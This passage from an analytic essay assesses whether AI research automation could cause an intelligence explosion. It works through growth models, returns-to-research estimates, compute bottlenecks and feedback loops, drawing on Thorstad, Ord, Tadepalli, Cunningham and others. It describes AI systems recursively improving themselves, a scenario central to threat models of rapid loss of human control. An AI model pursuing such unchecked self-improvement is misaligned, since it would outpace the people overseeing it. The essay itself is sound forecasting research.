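This argument is weak, for reasons Thorstad gives. Turing's case is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and nobody denies that returns can be high at that stage. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Nor did Turing's computer clearly have any ability to design things, so the example can't show that better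 designers build better designers.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad also argues that the proportionality thesis is false over the long run, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest take longer and longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad also cites an estimate that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that better researchers can't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems that are left to solve.

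I think most people who model intelligence explosions would accept all of this. Their usual reply is that the pace of progress also depends on how much effort goes into research. Chips kept improving at a regular pace through that eighteenfold fall because the industry put far more labour and money into research. People had to supply that extra effort, but if AI systems do the research, progress itself adds effort, since better software lets the same chips do more work. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that falling research productivity means only that a fixed amount of effort achieves less, which leaves open how much effort there will be.

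His objection from bottlenecks is that nobody can speed up some parts of the process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the remaining tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, factory construction and power generation might limit hardware improvement in the same way. The arithmetic is right, but the limit stays at ten times only if the fixed part stays at a tenth. If AI finds a way to shrink half of that tenth to nothing, the limit becomes twenty times. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to claim that the fixed part will keep shrinking quickly enough, which is a stronger claim than that AI will be very good at most research tasks.

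The limits on improving hardware are hard to dispute. According to Thorstad, the best circuits already use transistors only ten times the diameter of a typical atom, engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model fitted to such growth predicted that population would reach infinity in 2026.

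Limits of this kind guarantee that growth eventually ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts this and lists several possible ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a shortage of training data and flaws in the AI system that starts the process. He replies that a model of explosive growth can still be good if it fits over a large range before it fails. The population model failed after population had grown by only a small factor. If intelligence levels off only after growing a thousandfold, the ceiling will matter much less to anyone living through the rise. Neither writer has evidence on where the ceiling is.

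Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A survey he cites found that computing power increased exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, while performance increased at best linearly. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

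Part of this objection comes from the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings, which are used in chess and Go, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and it's unclear which description is better. This reply doesn't obviously work for weather forecasts. But scores in any of these fields don't directly measure how much a better AI system speeds up the design of the next one, which is what matters here.

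Thorstad generally argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has supplied any. This seems fair as a response to Chalmers. But Thorstad is attacking a strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. An acceleration that made AI a few hundred times more capable and then stopped could be compatible with everything he says.

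### The growth model

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad also criticises, has the contest between effort and difficulty as a fraction. The rate at which intelligence changes equals "optimization power" (the amount of design effort, weighted by quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence). The growth model is a more exact version of this. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and later writers applied it to AI:

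dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is the level of AI technology. In the simplest version it stands for efficiency, the amount of research work that one chip can do in a day.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *R* is research effort, the amount of research work going on at a given time.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is. A larger δ makes everything happen sooner.
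- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises it by only 41%, because researchers get in one another's way.
- β (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ / A^β. The numerator represents effort and the denominator difficulty, as in Bostrom's fraction. If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so the growth rate falls. With λ and β both equal to 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate, and keeping it steady requires doubling the number of researchers each time. The chip industry needed a smaller increase than this, since roughly eighteen times the effort was enough for about twenty doublings between 1971 and 2014.

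Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Research effort is then *C* × *A*, since doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of machine researchers that the chips can run. The growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). It rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

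This model already includes the effect that Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is below λ.

### A worked example

In the fully automated case, with hardware fixed and λ equal to 1, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(1−1/r). Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). If the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before it.

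| *r* | Each doubling's length, relative to the one before | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 11.5 months | 8 months | 8.2 years | 22.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | no end |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years | no end |

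Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 2, they take a little over three years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into the following six weeks or so. That final six-week stretch is not credible, but the three years before it might reasonably describe something that could happen.

With *r* at 1.07, efficiency still becomes infinite on a definite date, so this is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that some economists use. But it takes more than twenty-two years, and for most of that time it looks like ordinary exponential growth, with each doubling slightly shorter than the last. By contrast, Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18 months.

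Self-improvement can be fast even if it never becomes explosive. The figures in the table scale with the length of the first doubling. If full automation shortened the first doubling from twelve months to one, the first ten doublings would take about four and a half years even with *r* at 0.7, compared with 8.2 years for *r* at 1.07 and a twelve-month start. How much warning people will have therefore depends on the initial speed as well as on *r*.

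Duplicated work also slows the acceleration. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, and the model reaches infinity after 75 months instead of 41.

### Why one condition may not be enough

The simple model treats all research as one kind of work and represents it with a single number, *R*, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. People arguing about quality and quantity disagree about whether this is true. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The simple model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does.

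Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. *Capability*, written α, is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the output per unit of computing on the tasks AI can do. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. The tasks complement one another, so doing some very well only partly makes up for neglecting the rest. The parameter σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much doing some tasks well compensates for neglecting others. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all, as with a recipe that needs flour and eggs in fixed proportions.

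The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for machine labour equal to 9,000 more, and σ is 0.5. (These are invented figures, but the results follow from Tadepalli's formulas.)

- If AI can do half of the tasks, the company's research capacity equals 3,600 researchers. The people all work on the human half, which limits everything else.
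- If engineers then make the AI ten times as efficient, capacity rises only to about 3,960. It could never pass 4,000, however efficient the AI became.
- If the AI instead learns to do 90% of the tasks with no gain in efficiency, capacity rises to 10,000, because everybody and every chip is now fully useful.
- If it goes on to learn 99% of the tasks, capacity stays at 10,000. There is no more labour to use.
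- With 99% of the tasks and ten times the efficiency, capacity rises to 91,000.

Research capacity therefore has two upper limits. One is the total supply of human and machine labour, which rises with efficiency. The other is set by the tasks that only people can do, and it rises as AI automates more tasks and people concentrate on the rest. If α is the automated share of tasks, this second limit is the number of human researchers divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). When σ = 0 and α = 0.9, it is ten times the human workforce, the same figure as in Thorstad's algorithm.

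Each limit has to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* increases efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% (mu). The reasoning then goes like this:

1. A 1% rise in *A* makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.
2. It also increases the supply of machine labour by η%. After duplication, this can raise the growth rate by at most λη%. If progress is to accelerate, λη has to be greater than β.
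3. Meanwhile the smaller human-only share raises the limit set by human work by μ/(1−σ)%. After duplication, that allows the growth rate to rise by λμ/(1−σ)%. This too has to be greater than β, which is the same as saying that λμ has to be greater than (1−σ)β.
4. Research capacity can't exceed either limit for long, so the one that rises more slowly decides the outcome, and both inequalities have to hold.

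If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, the company gets nearly free machine labour on the automated tasks but still has to wait for everything else. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which some activities become very cheap and the ones that don't improve come to dominate the total cost. Even if an AI system could write and run any experiment in a second, people would still have to decide which experiments were worth running if the system couldn't.

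If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, there are too few workers. AI can do nearly everything, but the chips can run no more AI researchers than before, and those researchers are spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. In a field where ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers will progress more and more slowly, whatever share of them are machines.

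In this account, an explosion does not require full automation. Some tasks remain human-only at every level of technology, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. I think the only general answer to the objection from bottlenecks is to work out how fast a bottleneck has to shrink, as this account does. Whether real bottlenecks shrink that fast is an empirical question. In Tadepalli's central estimate, the capability condition is comfortably met and the efficiency condition is close to its threshold, at the 1.07 from the worked example.

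The model doesn't use "capability" and "efficiency" in their everyday senses. Capability covers only tasks that people can already do. If a new system writes better code than the old one at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call the new system more capable. This is because the old system could already write code and the new one produces more value per unit of computing. An AI system that became better than any human at choosing research directions would also count only as more efficient at that task. The problem of Radford and the students therefore now arises within each task, where quantity and quality are still interchangeable. This is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

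The model therefore does not cover an explosion led by superhuman judgement about research, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It also omits the computing that experiments use, since all its chips run AI researchers rather than test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress could fail to accelerate even if both inequalities hold.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same problem by tracing how each quantity affects the others. They use *elasticities*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. For them *A* is algorithmic efficiency in training, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Two loops connect *A* to its own rate of improvement:

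- Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder.
- Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this "core" loop is the elasticity of capabilities to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic improvement to capabilities.

Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. For example, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 2%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the total is 1.3. If each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by only 1%, the core loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows. The fully automated model is a special case in which the direct loop has strength 1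 − β and the core loop has strength λ, so the sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

This version makes fewer assumptions because it replaces a model of how human and machine researchers combine with a measurement of how much a more capable system speeds up research. However, there is almost no data on that speedup. The elasticities can also change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues expect some of them to fall. Further gains in capability may contribute less and less if experiments, data or human judgement don't keep up.

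They also expect growth spurts, in which AI accelerates one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For example, if training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one, the total can at most halve, even if the improved process comes to need no computing at all. The improvement possible within a single process can also be limited. If low-level software already gets 50% of the performance that a chip is capable of, research can at most double it. During a spurt, someone measuring the loops might find a total well above 1 and conclude that an explosion had begun.

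The size of training runs could also be a limit. Many algorithmic improvements seem to help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they have outgrown the computing available for training, and capability then stays at the square of that computing. With 1,000 units of computing, capability would stop at a million whether the algorithms were a thousand or a billion times better. Cunningham and colleagues also mention another possible explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If computing stopped growing, the same researchers might look for different kinds of improvements.

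Other feedback loops run through the economy, and they could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. More capable AI earns more money, the money pays for more chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of these loops add to that of the core loop. In the worked example, progress fizzles out with an *r* of 0.7. If the economic loops contributed another 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. This would take longer, because people would have to build factories and power stations. A single AI company can get part of this effect by earning more and buying a larger share of the world's chips, even if the economy as a whole doesn't change.

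Even if the sum is above 1, the capabilities that produce economic value may not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues separate these *broad* capabilities from *narrow* ones, which help to improve algorithms. Both depend on algorithms, but only narrow capabilities feed back into improving them, so broad capabilities could fall further and further behind without slowing the loop. This might happen if AI learns quickly wherever a computer can check the answer, as with faster code and much of mathematics, while other work requires data that nobody has collected. Broad capabilities would accelerate only if their gains from better algorithms didn't shrink too fast.

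A narrow acceleration might still turn into an intelligence explosion. A narrow system looking for better algorithms could find a method of learning from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. AI could also get much better at raising its benchmark scores without ever finding the deeper ideas that broad progress requires.

### Shapes of growth

In the growth model, there are no intermediate cases between steady exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite by a certain date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this to the form of the equation, where the speed of improvement depends on a power of *A*. Other forms give other shapes:

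- If the speed of improvement is constant, growth is linear.
- If it is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential.
- If it is proportional to *A* × log(*A*), growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite on every date.
- If it is proportional to *A*², or to any power of *A* above 1, then *A* becomes infinite in finite time. Ord calls this *singular* growth.

Growth of *A* × log(*A*) could arise if the number of AI researchers determines the rate of progress and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. This growth is much faster than its position in the list suggests. If *A* starts at 2 and its first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 7, 5 and 4 months. Ten doublings take three and a half years, a thousand take ten years, and a million take twenty. The singular growth in the worked example, with *r* at 1.07,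 took more than eight years for its first ten doublings. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is over any range that people are likely to see.

The equations also treat feedback as continuous, and Ord argues that this matters. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back, which is so short that people hardly notice the steps. AI research also moves in steps, but each can take months because somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*.

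If the generation time has a minimum above zero, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of trips fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, the generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that *A* stays below some ceiling. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the tenth trip takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on, the total time is infinite, and there is no singularity however large the gain on each trip. If the generation times shrink only slightly faster than that, adding 1 to *A* on every trip is enough to produce one.

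Generation times seem very unlikely to approach zero. Ord gives a range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around itself, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. The very short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so by themselves they would probably run out of improvements. He concludes that an explosion would normally involve growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

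Growth can still be very fast if there is a minimum time for each doubling. In the worked example with *r* at 2, the ninth doubling is the first to take less than a month. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because training takes that long. Efficiency then no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still doubles every month after the eighth doubling, which makes it 4,096 times higher every year.

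Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. Only the period of falling generation time would count as an acceleration, and it could be a fairly short part of the explosion.

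Whether AI growth is "faster than exponential" depends partly on the measure used. If one measure is the logarithm of another, as with Elo ratings, growth can be exponential on one and linear on the other. Singular growth doesn't depend on this choice, since a quantity and its logarithm either both become infinite by a certain date or both stay finite. But a system could reach an infinite value on some measures, such as time horizon, merely by becoming perfectly reliable at routine tasks.

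Thorstad objected that Chalmers's example of Turing was local, a single point that implies nothing about long-run growth. Ord reaches a similar conclusion for all measurements over a limited range, because low returns at one stage can give way to higher ones later. A measured *r* above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about levels of AI that nobody has yet observed. Tadepalli's model makes such an assumption by keeping its elasticities the same at every level of technology. Measurement is hardest when *r* is close to 1. In the worked example, an *r* of 1.07 produces about five and a half doublings in the first five years and an *r* of 1 produces five, a difference that would be easy to miss with today's rough measures of AI progress.

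## Estimates from past AI progress

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. When both rates have been steady, *r* is the first divided by the second.

These calculations express growth rates as natural logarithms, so a quantity that triples every year grows at 1.10 and one that doubles grows at 0.69. For example, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. Both rates are 1.10, so *r* equals 1.

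### What counts as research effort

Progress is easiest to measure in computer chess, where programs have ratings. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate *r* at about 0.83 for chess, using the record of the open-source program Stockfish. But they point out that "effort" could mean the few people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the smaller group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower *r*. They also found that often no available measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference.

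For language models, the measure of research effort can determine whether *r* is above or below 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and staff at the leading AI companies at 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by about 23% a year, a rate of 0.21. Dividing efficiency growth by that rate instead would give an *r* of about 4.4. If effort includes computing for experiments as well as staff, it grows at about 1.15, and *r* falls to 0.8.

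Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ran into the same problem. When they measured effort by the number of published papers on language processing, their central estimate of *r* for language models was 1.89. When they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025 instead, the implied *r* was about 0.96. Neither measure is right, because each leaves out research that language models draw on. Language models use "residual connections", a design feature that came largely from work on computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers learn from academics outside the company. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise *r*, since academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have.

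### The published estimates

Two other estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates progress after AI has automated AI research, assuming the computing power for experiments stays constant. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how quickly software has improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs have grown.

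| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | | 0.25–3.10 |
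| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Tadepalli's own range covers 95% of his simulations, and he calculated the chess range from a standard error. Most of the others are 90% intervals or ranges of plausible values.

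Most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible both with a self-sustaining acceleration and with one that dies out. SAT solvers are the clearest exception among the individual fields, but high returns there are weak evidence about language models. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and Erdil and colleagues think simply dividing growth rates probably overstates the returns in that field.

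The table also contains less independent evidence than its length suggests, because several of the estimates near 1 rely partly on the same source. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, apparently the same work as the survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Ho and Whitfill also took their statistical method from that survey.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

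In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. He estimates a return for each, and both have to be above 1. The estimates use six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Yearly growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Yearly growth in AI time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
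| Share of time-horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index, or how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between research tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency return is the first input divided by the second, or 1.07. The first input, a growth rate of 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, a rate of 1.17. The other three estimates concern the computing needed for training. They are 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and only 0.09 for improvements that help models of every size equally. Using a single estimate instead of the average would give an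 efficiency return anywhere from 0.1 to 1.36.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the automated share from time horizons:

1. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person.
2. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. He counts tasks by the hours they take, so the automated share is the share of working hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.
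4. He assumes that, among tasks longer than four hours, each doubling of length reduces the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion. A tail index of 1.31 makes that proportion about 60%.

Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would leave them with 20% and another with 8%. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Better software therefore shrinks the human-only share at a rate of about 1.16 a year. His capability condition requires a rate of 0.34, so the capability return is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

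This margin is sensitive to the tail index and to σ. The tail index comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, the index would have been 0.52 and the capability return about 1.4. Setting σ to 0, so that doing some tasks well can't make up for neglecting others, lowers the return by a similar amount. With both changes, the return falls to about 0.54. In his simulations, which vary all six inputs, the median capability return is 2.01.

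Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their ranges. Both conditions held in 49%, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it is a share of combinations from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He also thinks historical data this noisy can't support a precise probability, even if the model is right.

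He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely limit, because the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. At the central values, doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration. The same doubling cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do to about two-fifths of what it was. This raises the limit set by human work elevenfold, though it does not raise research capacity itself by that factor.

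According to Tadepalli, knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The model produced an explosion in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

However, the finding assumes that AI will become able to do long tasks in the same way as it did shorter ones. Choosing a research direction and finding out a year later whether it was a good one may differ from a ten-hour programming task in more than length. If AI systems keep failing at such work, capability could become the limit even though time horizons keep growing.

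### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It is unclear whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power by designing better experiments and learning more from each one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' past purchases to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between computing and labor, the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages.

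If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for an explosion to depend on *r* in the usual way. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing eventually limits research, however many machine researchers there are. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next proportional gain easier to find. But then a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

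They obtained opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. When they counted all research computing as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour was a good substitute for computing. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

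Suppose a company acquires ten times as much research computing, but its best model takes ten times as much computing to train. Measured by total computing, the company has ten times the resources for experiments. Measured by the number of large experiments it can run, it has no more than before, and each experiment costs far more. So as chip prices fell, research computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Whether the companies' purchases look like substitution depends on whether researchers need more computing or more large experiments.

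Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They had better data for the one that counts all computing. But accounting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Their data on research computing are also very rough. Based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used one-third as much computing for research as for training every year. If the true ratio was different, this would affect the elasticity only if the ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, so they acknowledge that the −0.10 could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one.

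Much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If people can already learn something from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but a constant advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If machine researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, a fixed supply of chips would allow more and more useful experiments.

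Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case with an elasticity of 1. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so holding computing fixed cuts the effective returns to a third of *r*. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. Whether an explosion is plausible therefore depends as much on the need for experiments as on the value of *r*.

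### How much a more capable model must help

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a more capable model would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine a model's benchmark results into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

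The calculation has three steps:

1. With an *r* of 1, about 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient.
2. Across past models, doubling the computing used in training has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points. If better algorithms help as much as extra computing does, an efficiency gain of 15% is worth about one point.
3. The loop sustains itself if that extra point raises research productivity by at least another 15%.

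To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic engineers surveyed for the documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

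Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. People's work is also only part of research, so research output rises by less than their productivity does. All of this suggests that the true figure has been below 9%.

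But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For example, if productivity had risen from 1 to 1.4 over the first eight points and from 1.4 to 4 over the last eight, the gain per point would have been 4% in the first half and 14% in the second. The average would still be 9%, but the gain in the second half would be close to the threshold.

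The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which covers the whole process of building a model. A tenfold gain would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which is less than the 9% but still more than the 4% from a doubling. The threshold would instead be higher than 15% if better algorithms mostly help very large models, because they would then add fewer points when training runs stop growing.

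Their paper also suggests estimating the effect of each point from the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. If companies spend their money efficiently, an extra point raises research effort by about 15% to 30% of that share. For the increase to reach 15%, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what the companies spend.

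### Extrapolating from human-led research

Almost all these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. Ho and Whitfill note that economists designed the growth model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts practically unlimited progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

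Dividing growth rates also assumes that growth was steady, which it may not have been. Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tadepalli compares staff growth since late 2022 with changes in running costs between April 2024 and November 2025, and adds training data that go back to 2012. If the pace of progress changed over those years, his ratio combines periods with different growth rates.

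The estimates also mostly measure efficiency, so they do not show what greater intelligence would do for research. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If a more intelligent researcher is worth far more than several ordinary ones, the true returns could be higher than estimated. But if progress should be measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably been slower, which would make the returns lower.

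AI companies have much of the information that would narrow these ranges. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they have used to train models since 2024, how many of their staff are researchers, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

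Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. One experiment could give researchers different computing budgets at random to measure how much a shortage of chips slows them down. Others could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But at the scale of the best current models, such a test takes enough computing to train one of those models, and very few organisations have that much.

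## Experiments with systems that improve AI

Experiments can show directly what happens when machines do AI research, though only on a small scale. Most of the recent ones use AI *agents*, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a command line.

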